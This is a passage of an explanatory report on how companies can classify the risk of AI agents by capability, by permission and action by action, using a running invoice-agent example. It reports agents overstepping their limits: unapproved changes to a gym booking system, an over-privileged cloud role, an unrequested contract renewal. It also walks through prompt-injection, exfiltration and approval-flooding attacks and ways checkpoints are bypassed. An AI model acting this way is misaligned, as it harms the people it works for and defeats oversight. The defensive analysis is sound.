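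Other simple measures of training have similar problems. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

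Training compute can still help a regulator choose which models to test first, but it doesn't help the company classify its invoice agent, because the model's training compute is the same whether or not the agent has a payment credential.

### Adding autonomy, generality and impact

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose a profile of agents with four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is roughly how far an agent can affect its environment. Unlike a single scale of ability, the profile can distinguish a highly capable model that only answers questions from a less capable one that runs a factory.

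Part of this improvement comes from measuring permissions indirectly. An agent's efficacy depends on its permissions as well as its skill, since even a skilled agent can't change a record without write access. Generality also depends on both, because an agent needs broad skills and access to many kinds of system to do many kinds of work. Goal complexity, meaning how complicated a goal the agent can pursue, is the closest of the four to a measure of ability alone.

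An agent's autonomy depends mostly on how it is designed. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the first level the user directs the work, and at the last the user can only watch or stop the agent. They treat the level as the developer's choice, separate from the model's ability, and suggest certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The invoice agent's user is an approver for payments, because the agent's permissions don't allow a payment to be sent until a person releases it.

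Anthropic's framework combines what a model is able to do with how it is deployed. One of its threat models covers AI systems that could secretly work against their users' interests. It applies only if people rely heavily on the system, the system has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it can act independently and hide what it is doing. Only the last condition is about ability. A customer could therefore bring an agent closer to meeting the conditions by giving it more access, without changing the model.

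A profile is more informative than a capability class but goes out of date sooner, because it has to change whenever the agent's access changes.

### Which of the four events would change the class?

The table compares a class based only on the model's ability with a profile that includes autonomy and impact.

| Event | Class by ability | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| A user connects the supplier portal | Stays the same | Impact rises, because the agent can change supplier records |
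| A cloud job arrives with access to the store of secrets | Stays the same | Impact and autonomy rise, because the agent can obtain a credential and pay without a person's release |
| The agent starts a sub-agent with its own token | Stays the same, unless the sub-agent runs a more able model | The sub-agent needs a profile of its own |
| The agent reads planted instructions | Stays the same | Stays the same |

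Starting a sub-agent is the only event that could change an agent's ability-based class, and only if the sub-agent runs a more capable model than the one the reviewer assessed.

In the profile, the cloud job moves the user from approver towards observer. The software still prompts a person to release every draft, so a reviewer who read only the product's design would still record "approver". The reviewer would have to know about the service account to record the correct level.

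Neither method changes its result when the agent reads the planted invoice, but a model test can help the company choose a safer model beforehand. Before buying the agent, the company could compare how often different models obey planted instructions and choose one that rarely does. This would make a theft less likely, but it would not limit how much the agent could pay out if an attack succeeded.

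## Can agents be classified by what they are permitted to do?

A company can limit how much a hijacked invoice agent could pay out by restricting the agent's permissions, but it can't establish that limit through testing. It can also base the agent's risk class on those permissions. The class then reflects most of the changes in the example, as long as someone recalculates it when the permissions change.

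### Sorting permissions into tiers

The simplest method sorts permissions into tiers and gives the agent the tier of its most powerful permission. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of access that a single familiar service may offer. At the supplier portal, they might look like this:

| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| Search | Look up a delivery date |
| Change | Correct a delivery date |
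| Send | Message a supplier |
| Administer | Give another account access to the portal |

A reviewer can apply these tiers from a list of tools in a few minutes, but their order doesn't reliably reflect how dangerous each action is. Reading the company's payment credential is far more dangerous than correcting a delivery date. Disclosure is also hard to undo, while the company can usually correct a wrong date. The reviewer therefore has to consider what the agent can read, and should put a credential in the same tier as whatever it gives access to.

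OpenAI suggests a more direct measure, the maximum completed effect. This is the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. On the day the invoice agent was approved, its maximum completed effect was a misleading draft payment, because a person still had to release the money. The measure depends on approval steps as well as permissions.

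An approval step limits only the action it covers. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies for a person to send. The person can stop a bad reply, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another route.

### Rules about combinations

Tiers rate each permission separately, so they miss permissions that are dangerous only together. The best-known rule about combinations comes from Willison (2025), who advises users in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* not to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent.

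Almost any way for an agent to send data out can complete the trifecta. If a tool loads an image from a web address or shows the user a link to click, an attacker can have the agent put stolen data in the address. A single tool server can also supply all three parts. Willison describes one for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read an attacker's public bug report, read private code, and publish that code in a proposed change.

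Vendors usually stop such attacks by blocking the route through which data leaves, but they can't do this for users who combine tools from several vendors. Willison also distrusts filters advertised as catching 95 per cent of attacks, since attackers can word an instruction in endless ways.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It defines three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
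- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the agent, such as a record or a file. Meta wants agents to have no more than two of these properties within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. A new session starts with a prompt that contains nothing from earlier work. An agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't operate autonomously, and at minimum needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

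Meta describes three ways an email assistant could meet the rule. It could read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment without private data, which removes B. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

Because C includes changing state, the rule covers sabotage and unwanted payments as well as stolen data. But Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent with A and C can do harm even without B. For example, an agent that reads strangers' comments and edits a company's public website could be tricked into defacing the site, even if the agent has no access to private data. Meta also warns that meeting the rule isn't sufficient protection, and that the rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. An agent with only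 two of the three properties may therefore still belong in a high-risk class.

### When the invoice agent's class flips

The table applies Meta's rule and OpenAI's measure to the invoice agent after each event.

| Stage | A | B | C | Maximum completed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | Yes | Yes | No | A misleading draft |
| User connects the supplier portal | Yes | Yes | Yes | A false supplier record |
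| Cloud job arrives | Yes | Yes | Yes | A payment that no person released |
| Agent starts a sub-agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same, by either agent |
| Agent reads the planted invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same |

The agent's class changes when the user connects the portal, which also completes the trifecta. Under Meta's rule, the agent should then stop working autonomously.

The planted invoice doesn't change the agent's class, because the agent has had property A since its first day. The rule depends on whether an agent can read untrusted material, so the company can classify the agent correctly without detecting the malicious invoice.

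The "No" at approval is lenient. Treating a draft payment like Meta's draft email is reasonable, but starting a cloud job changes state. A reviewer could disregard that change if every job ran a fixed text-recognition program that couldn't send data out. If the agent can choose the job's commands, it probably had all three properties from the beginning. The closure calculation in an earlier section also showed that the agent was dangerous on its first day.

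The rule also can't show any further increase in danger once the agent has all three properties. The cloud job leaves the class unchanged, even though the worst outcome changes from a false record to a payment. A company that reopened its review only when the class changed would examine the portal and miss the credential, so the company should also track the maximum completed effect.

Suppose the company responds to the first flip by requiring a person to approve every change to the portal. The agent then returns to A and B and can continue working. When the cloud job arrives, the agent gains a way to pay without approval, so its class flips again. This time the change would prompt a review of the credential.

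Meta also allows an agent to switch between pairs of properties during a session, if the switch blocks a path of attack. An agent might browse the web with A and C, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Disconnecting the mailbox wouldn't remove A from the invoice agent, because the invoices it had read would still be in its prompt. The agent would need a new session with only checked details, such as an invoice number and an amount.

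### Recalculating the class for each new permission

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies put permissions at the centre of their May 2026 guidance, because an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. They define privilege compromise as an agent gaining more access than its function needs. A bad setting or an inherited role can cause this without an attacker.

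The agencies present their procurement scenario, described earlier, as a confused deputy attack. The attacker sends carefully worded requests to the agent, which then does things that an ordinary user couldn't do.

In a second scenario, an organisation adds an outside scheduling component to its customer-support agent without a thorough review, and gives it broad access at start-up. The agent stores this permission and keeps relying on it after an attacker compromises the component. The attacker can then use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check each time. Because the organisation hasn't separated its agents properly, the attacker also reaches those that handle billing and refunds.

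To prevent this, a company could recalculate an agent's class whenever it gains a permission:

1. The program that connects tools or issues tokens keeps the new permission inactive.
2. It adds the permission to the agent's record, along with anything the agent could obtain by using it, and works out the new class and maximum completed effect.
3. If both stay within the approval, the permission becomes active and the program logs it.
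4. If either exceeds the approval, a person refuses the permission, adds an approval step, or accepts the higher class and the duties that come with it.

Most changes would stop at step 3, so the company wouldn't need a meeting for each one. OpenAI similarly recommends blocking any new action added to an approved tool until the tool's owner has reviewed it.

The class can also fall when the company removes a permission, but removal doesn't erase what the agent has already obtained. If the agent copied the payment credential before the cloud job ended, the company has to cancel the credential before it lowers the class.

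An agent's permissions can also change after an action is approved but before it is carried out. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue when the company's software cuts the agent's trading limit because of new evidence about the market. A program that checks only for the earlier approval would still send the order.

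Shajari's solution is to number each version of the agent's authority. If an order was approved under version 41 and the agent is now on version 42, the checkpoint rejects the order and the agent has to request approval again. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker in a single field, so it is unclear how well it would work in other fields.

### Checking what a purchase or call brings back

Recalculating at step 2 is easy when a user connects a named tool. It is harder when the agent orders something that comes with extra access, as happened with the cloud job. Zhu and Wang designed their quarantine for the second case.

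In the main example, an agent is allowed to spend up to twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. It buys a machine within that limit from a provider it was allowed to call. The order matches its instructions, and the receipt is genuine. But the machine comes with an administrator's credential and can affect outside networks. Every check on the purchase passes because none covers the access that comes with the machine.

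A spending limit can also fail in other ways. An agent allowed only one free worker might use four aliases to enrol four, without spending anything. Or it might get a refund for a service whose credential still works. The refund restores its budget, so it can buy a second credential while keeping the first.

Zhu and Wang put a broker, a trusted program, between the agent and the provider. It handles a new resource in six steps, shown here for the invoice agent's cloud job:

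1. **Propose.** The agent requests a text-recognition job, and the broker checks that it may order one.
2. **Reserve.** The broker sets aside the money or quota that the job needs.
3. **Dispatch.** The broker sends the order to the cloud provider.
4. **Quarantine.** The provider creates the job, but the broker prevents it from starting and keeps any credentials away from the agent.
5. **Resolve.** The broker reads the provider's records to find out what the job can do. It discovers the service account and its access to the store of secrets.
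6. **Activate.** The broker decides whether the agent may use the job, considering everything else the agent already has. It refuses this one.

If the broker had accepted the job, the agent would have received a reference to the job but no credential. Each protected use would have required a single-use permit, and the broker would have checked again at the moment of use that nothing relevant had changed.

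Zhu and Wang's 60 test sequences covered paid services, usage quotas, computing environments, credentials and sub-agents. The rules stopped 25 of the 40 unsafe sequences at activation, 5 during delivery and 10 when the agent tried to use the resource. This suggests that a single check at activation would not have been enough. Six simpler checks, such as one based only on the amount, accepted all 60 sequences, but Zhu and Wang had designed the sequences to pass these checks.

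They also tested 18 cases with real software containers (isolated packages for running programs). The two harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised start. In a separate timing test, the full set of checks took about two thousandths of a second for a typical sequence, not counting storage, networks or the provider's own work. That delay would be small compared with the time a cloud job takes to start.

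These are small tests of whether the rules work as designed. The credentials were harmless dummies, no model chose the actions and no cloud provider took part. The accompanying safety proofs depend on eleven assumptions, including these:

- Every new resource and every protected use goes through the broker.
- The provider's records are authentic, and the broker interprets them correctly or assumes the worst.
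- The broker can tell when two names refer to the same person, agent or resource.
- Checking the permit and carrying out the action happen as one step, so nothing can change in between.

An agent with a shell would probably violate the first assumption, because it could request a cloud job by running a command. Zhu and Wang exclude general shell access and direct network access from their claim. A job that starts as soon as the provider creates it would also be a problem, because its code could obtain the service account's token before the broker checks anything.

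Getting enough information may also be difficult. Zhu and Wang checked 32 published descriptions from four agent and commerce protocols and one benchmark for 39 facts that the broker needs. Of the 1,248 possible entries, 1,230 were missing. No description was sufficient by itself, so a company would have to query each provider about the actual resource and write rules for interpreting the answers.

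The design covers the cloud job and could cover the sub-agent. It excludes ordinary tool connections unless they create something like a new account or credential, so it would apply to the supplier portal only if connecting to it did that. It doesn't detect planted instructions, though it can restrict what the agent does after reading them.

### What happened when Android changed its permission requests

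Phone makers had to decide much earlier whether to ask users for approval once or during use. Early versions of Google's Android showed an app's list of permissions before installation, and the user had to accept the entire list or do without the app.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 per cent paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3 per cent of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

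From 2015, Android 6.0 instead prompted users to grant sensitive permissions, such as location or camera access, when an app first needed them. This gave users some context for the request, because someone who had just tapped a camera button could see why the app needed the camera.

Android asked users for a permission when an app first needed it, and the answer usually applied to later uses, even in a different context. Someone might want a map app to know their location while they are looking at the map, but not when it runs in the background. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, studied 131 Android users and found that asking only on first use gave the wrong result about 15 per cent of the time.

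Better timing didn't solve the comprehension problem either. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) found that only 6.1 per cent of users could accurately infer the scope of a permission group from the information shown on their phone.

A company therefore shouldn't expect the employee who connects the supplier portal to work out the agent's new class from a prompt. Software can calculate the class, and the prompt can show the result, for example that the agent will be able to change bank details without approval. The company can also send the question to someone responsible for the agent, which phone owners generally can't do. But people tire of frequent requests.

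### Permissions that an agent never uses

A class based on permissions can overstate the risk of the work an agent actually does. Suppose the invoice agent has permission to delete purchase orders because someone copied an employee's role, but it has never deleted one. It would get the same class as an agent that deletes orders every day.

This is partly correct, because a planted instruction could make the agent use the permission for the first time. But the company can easily lower the agent's class by removing the permission. Android 11, released in 2020, similarly reset the sensitive permissions of apps that people hadn't opened for a few months. A company could remove any permission its agent hadn't used for 90 days, though the agent might then fail at a yearly task, such as closing the accounts.

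Just-in-time provisioning avoids this by granting access for a specific task and removing it afterwards. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) uses the term zero standing privilege for the stricter principle that an agent has access only while working on a task that needs it. The six agencies likewise recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, narrower permissions for sub-tasks and just-in-time credentials for anything privileged or high-impact.

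Short-lived credentials are very effective against theft, because a thief who finds an expired one in a log can't use it. If the invoice agent works through three batches a day and gets a ten-minute credential for each, a valid credential exists for 30 minutes a day, or about 2 per cent of the time.

Just-in-time credentials are much less effective against prompt injection. An agent reads a planted invoice while it is processing a batch, when its credentials are valid. If it can get new credentials automatically, the attacker can also have it request them. A just-in-time agent's class should therefore depend on what it can obtain without a person's approval. Otherwise an agent that could request anything would have the lowest class whenever it was idle and held no credentials.

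Expiry also leaves some work for the people responding to an attack. OpenAI points out that ending a task may not cancel a token already issued to another service, and that cancelling a credential doesn't stop work already under way. A company therefore needs a way to cancel issued tokens and a way to stop work in progress.

### Services that offer only broad permissions

Agents can be classified by their permissions only as precisely as the connected services allow. The six agencies give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

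The supplier portal might have one write permission that covers both delivery dates and bank details. The company could not then limit the agent to changing dates, and would have to either refuse the connection or accept the higher risk class.

It could also build a gateway, a small program that holds the portal credential and forwards only changes to delivery dates. The agent can use the gateway but never receives the credential, so its effective authority is smaller than what the portal's own permission allows. Someone has to build the gateway and update it when the portal changes. That is worth doing for a service that many agents use, but for a portal with a few orders a month, it may be cheaper to have a person enter the dates.

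A narrower permission might have helped in a case described by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). An AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. If the booking system had enforced a permission limited to the user's own bookings, the assistant couldn't have removed anyone else.

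### Permitted actions that nobody authorised

Even carefully chosen permissions allow some harmful actions. The six agencies describe an agent with broad write access for installing security updates. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this even when the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group.

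The company could prevent this attack by denying the agent write access to logs, as the agencies recommend. They also advise requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. Both measures depend on someone anticipating the danger.

The action in OpenAI's example is harder to prevent this way. An invoice agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount are both permitted, but renewing means signing a contract, which the company never asked the agent to do.

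Paying an approved invoice and paying for the renewal are hard to distinguish by the payment permission, because both may involve the same account and vendor and a similar sum. The company could require every payment to match an approved invoice, which would block the renewal until somebody approved an invoice for it. This rule would in effect add the payment's purpose to the permission.

Purpose is harder to check when harm comes from several steps. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome that nobody approved. A rule such as Meta's can identify some dangerous combinations in advance, but it applies equally to an agent that updates a delivery date and one that uses the same permission to send a supplier its competitors' prices.

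## Can risk be judged action by action?

In action-based classification, a program judges the risk of each action just before it happens, so a single class no longer has to describe the whole agent. This relies on software being able to distinguish between actions that use the same permission. For example, when the agent writes to the supplier portal, software can often tell a corrected delivery date from a message that reveals competitors' prices.

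That program, the checkpoint, sits between the model and its tools. It receives the proposed action with its arguments and some context, such as who started the task and what the agent has already done. It can then allow the action, refuse it, narrow it or ask a person. A company might want these decisions for the invoice agent:

| Proposed action | Decision |
|---|---|
| Change one order's delivery date | Allow |
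| Send a supplier the whole purchase-order file | Narrow to that supplier's own orders |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Ask a person |
| Read the payment credential | Refuse |

Surapani and colleagues consider the tool call the right moment for this decision. Catching a confused deputy at that point requires information about where the content behind the call came from, as well as who delegated the task.

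When a company sees an action also matters. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a company using an outside agent service may get logs of completed steps but no way to intercept steps before they happen, so it could discover a bad payment but not stop it.

### Scores and firm prohibitions

A person can't look at every action, so the checkpoint needs a way to pick out the ones that matter. Muruaga gives each action an impact score based on three factors, each between 0 and 1:

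impact = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × blast radius + w₃ × data sensitivity

Blast radius means how much damage the action could do. The company sets the weights and a threshold. If an action scores above the threshold, the agent needs a single-use approval token, valid only for that action with those exact arguments in that session. An approval to pay one supplier €900 therefore can't be used for any other payment.

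The next table uses invented ratings, equal weights and a threshold of 0.5.

| Action | Irreversibility | Blast radius | Sensitivity | Score | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a delivery date | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | No |
| Release a batch of payments | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Read the payment credential | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.43 | No |

The result for the credential is clearly wrong. Reading a credential changes nothing, so a reviewer might rate the action as reversible and narrow in effect, and those two low ratings offset the highest possible rating for sensitivity. Giving sensitivity more weight would fix this case, but the agent might then need approval each time it read a confidential purchase order.

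The company should instead prohibit the agent from reading the credential and apply that rule separately from the score. Otherwise, a feature that looks harmless enough can offset the one that makes the action unacceptable. Muruaga uses the score only to decide whether an action needs approval. The action must pass five other checks, and a low score can't make up for failing any of them.

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, protect restrictions in a similar way. Their checkpoint works in stages, and a later stage can tighten an earlier decision but never relax it. One of the stages compares the evidence that the agent can act correctly, S, with an estimate of the risk that a single action doesn't reveal. It allows the action only if

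S ≥ U + SB + RG + ε,

where ε is a safety margin. U stands for uncertainty about whether the agent's behaviour has drifted, SB for systematic bias against some group of people, and RG for the gap between how an action looks alone and what it means in a sequence. They haven't yet tested the method empirically, and they present the three terms as a conjecture that others may need to extend.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

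Marín and Chaudhary illustrate the last term with bank transfers. One transfer of $4,800 is normal, but five in a row to the same destination suggest that someone is splitting a large sum to avoid a reporting limit. A checkpoint that evaluates each transfer with no record of the earlier ones would allow all five.

The same problem arises with two different actions, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing its contents to a stranger. Each action might pass if checked separately.

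A capable model may notice where a sequence of actions is heading and stop, but not reliably. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulated office workspace and a series of requests that began with harmless edits and later included a risky one. An attack counted as successful only if the agent left a file in a state defined beforehand as unsafe. Across nine models, 44.4 per cent of attacks succeeded, with rates from 20.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Both are small models, and stronger ones may do better. The test had no outside checkpoint, so it shows the risk of relying on the model's own judgement.

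### Policies on paths

Kaptein and colleagues proposed in March 2026, under the subtitle *Policies on Paths*, that a checkpoint should judge each action together with the steps before it. They define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent, with registered details such as its purpose and owner.
- P is its path so far, meaning the completed steps with their inputs and outputs.
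- s\* is the proposed next action, including its arguments.
- Σ is a record that all the company's agents share, for example of which agents have read which kinds of data.

The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. It must be deterministic, so that an auditor who enters the same information gets the same result.

Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It can forbid email entirely, but it can't forbid email only after the agent has read a confidential file. Instructions in the model's prompt don't count as a policy in this sense, because they make a bad path less likely without blocking it.

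The company combines its policies into one score for each step:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

This formula handles firm prohibitions better than a weighted average does. If any policy returns 1, v is 1 whatever the others return. But many low scores can combine into a high one. If 20 policies each return 0.05, v is about 0.64, and the checkpoint may block an action that no policy would have blocked on its own.

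Depending on v, the checkpoint lets the action pass, blocks it and ends the task, or steers the agent, perhaps by adding a hint to its prompt or asking a person. For most rules, the checkpoint can track a few running values, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read and whether a person has approved anything, instead of rereading the whole path each time.

One of their example policies shows how hard such rules are to write. It assigns each piece of data a sensitivity level. When the agent tries to send anything outside, the policy scores the action by dividing the highest level the agent has read by the maximum level. Suppose the invoice agent has read purchase orders at level 3 of 4. Every later write to the supplier portal then scores 0.75, even one that only corrects a delivery date. Because the agent reads purchase orders in almost every task, a threshold low enough to protect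 the prices would also block nearly all its work on the portal.

The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such a checkpoint. The scores in Kyvvu's current version indicate severity, because nobody yet has enough labelled records to turn them into probabilities.

### Session rules under attack

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* has a simpler kind of path rule and extensive tests. The checkpoint enforces the forbidden pairs described earlier by remembering which types of action the agent has used in the session. This is part of one of six checks, all of which an action must pass:

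1. The agent has a verified identity in the chain of delegation.
2. The action is within the agent's permissions and budget, and completes no forbidden combination.
3. It belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
4. It has an approval token if its impact score requires one.
5. The checkpoint can record it. If the log is unavailable, the action doesn't happen.
6. It fits the purpose that the user declared at the start.

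Muruaga's main security test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while attackers try to redirect them. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, instead of waiting for an attack to redirect the model. The results therefore measure the checkpoint rather than the model's resistance to attacks.

| Attacker's aim | Success without the checkpoint | Success with it |
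|---|---|---|
| Send data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroy something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulate records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Of the 609 attacks, 18 still succeeded. In 14 of those, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, usually creating a calendar event. The checkpoint checks the type of action but not most of its arguments, so it couldn't distinguish a wanted event from an unwanted one. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, 60.4 per cent of the attacks that needed only one harmful action got through for similar reasons. An attacker who read data in one session and sent it in another also succeeded, because the checkpoint starts each session with an empty history.

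The checkpoint also stopped some legitimate work. Muruaga measured how many of the users' tasks an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished while under attack, first with a simulated person answering approval requests and then with every request refused.

| Setting | No checkpoint | Simulated approver | All requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 86.7% | 81.5% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
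| Travel | 59.8% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| Messaging | 73.0% | 60.0% | 56.5% |

Overall, the agent finished 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks with the approver and 13.9 points fewer without it. Computing time was negligible, at about a quarter of a millisecond per check for all but the slowest 1 per cent.

The forbidden pairs have the same problem as the sensitivity rule. If the invoice agent's declared task includes reading purchase orders and writing to the portal, the company has to allow that pair, and the ban then no longer stops the agent from writing one supplier's prices where another supplier can see them.

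### CaMeL, Progent and more recent results

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with this difficulty by tracking where data goes. It separates the instructions that determine the agent's steps from the data those steps handle. A planted sentence in an invoice can still supply a false value, but it can't add a step to the plan. Each value also carries a label that limits where it may go. These labels could let a delivery date reach the portal but block a competitor's price, even though both came from purchase orders. The design is inflexible, because some tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something.

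Progent (Shi et al., 2025) uses rules about individual tools. According to Muruaga's summary, 1.0 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded when software generated the rules, and none did when people wrote them. On Agent Security Bench, 3.9 per cent succeeded with software-generated rules. In Muruaga's own comparison, Progent with handwritten rules finished 59.7 per cent of the banking tasks and 88.5 per cent of the office tasks. Those rates are 9.1 and 7.7 percentage points below the undefended agent's in the table above, and about the same as those of *Bounded Agents*.

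Newer models resist planted instructions much better, even without these defences. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, using the versions of two coding agents available in July. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check of each action, and OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review.

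| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without action checks | With automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The checks cut successful attacks on Codex by about two-thirds, but almost no attacks on Claude Code succeeded even without them. The test didn't include either company's own browser safeguards, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

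A model that ignores planted instructions can still do harm by going further than the user asked in trying to help. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because the role didn't match the request. No third-party text was involved, so a defence only against prompt injection would have missed it.

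### How carefully people approve

Many of these designs send difficult cases to a person, but people rarely refuse. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97 per cent of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent.

Most of the requests are probably safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This decline is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they get so many requests. However, the testers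 might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects.

People also avoid the prompts. Almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Refusing didn't always help either. One interviewee turned down several requests, then watched the agent try another approach and didn't know whether it still respected the limit.

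An attacker can exploit human approval by flooding a person with requests. In simulations for *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), flooding always worked against one type of approver when requests were unlimited, and about half the time when they were limited. The study's designs averaged only 0.75 prompts per ordinary AgentDojo task, so checkpoints don't require constant prompting.

The number of prompts may matter less than their content. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it shows what a series of actions will lead to. For the invoice agent, a prompt reading "this will change where we pay Supplier X" would probably get more attention than one showing the raw tool call.

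### How often automatic approvers are wrong

Auto mode gives the approver's job to another model, which reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that it can't talk the approver into a bad decision, and the tool results, where planted instructions would appear. Anthropic has published several error rates:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
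| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |

The first three results come from the earlier article. If 0.4 per cent of harmless tool calls are blocked, an agent making 1,000 of them would have about four blocked, which is tolerable because it can usually find another way. The misses are more serious. In most of those Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

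The automatic approver was still far better than the testers. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and someone who reviews one important change a week may do much better than someone on their fiftieth prompt.

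### How many companies let agents act without approval

In October 2026, the security company Illumio published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70 per cent said their organisations now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Although 84 per cent claimed they could see how AI systems access data, only 49 per cent could see and audit every action an agent took. The rest would struggle to apply a rule about sequences of actions, because they don't have a complete record of them.

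Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports a survey that asked respondents to name their two main controls. A quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which was the least common answer. In the same survey, 26 per cent were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision. Illumio sells tools for restricting access between systems, so it benefits from these findings, and the answers are the respondents' own estimates.

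Another survey suggests that some companies are becoming more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August, 56 per cent of respondents with autonomous agents allowed some changes to live systems without human review or were preparing to within a year, down from 75 per cent in July. A fall that large in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered the survey.

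### What a checkpoint needs

Judging actions works only if every relevant action passes through the checkpoint, which security engineers call complete mediation. An agent that can run code may be able to bypass the checkpoint by contacting a service directly. A company may also leave gaps on purpose to save time. For example, auto mode doesn't send file reads or edits inside the project folder to its approving model. This is sensible for code that a team can restore, but not for a folder that contains a payment key.

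The checkpoint must also be able to work out an action's effect from its arguments. "Pay €900 to account X" passes this test, but many shell commands don't. Suppose the invoice agent asks to run:

```
python3 tidy_invoices.py
```

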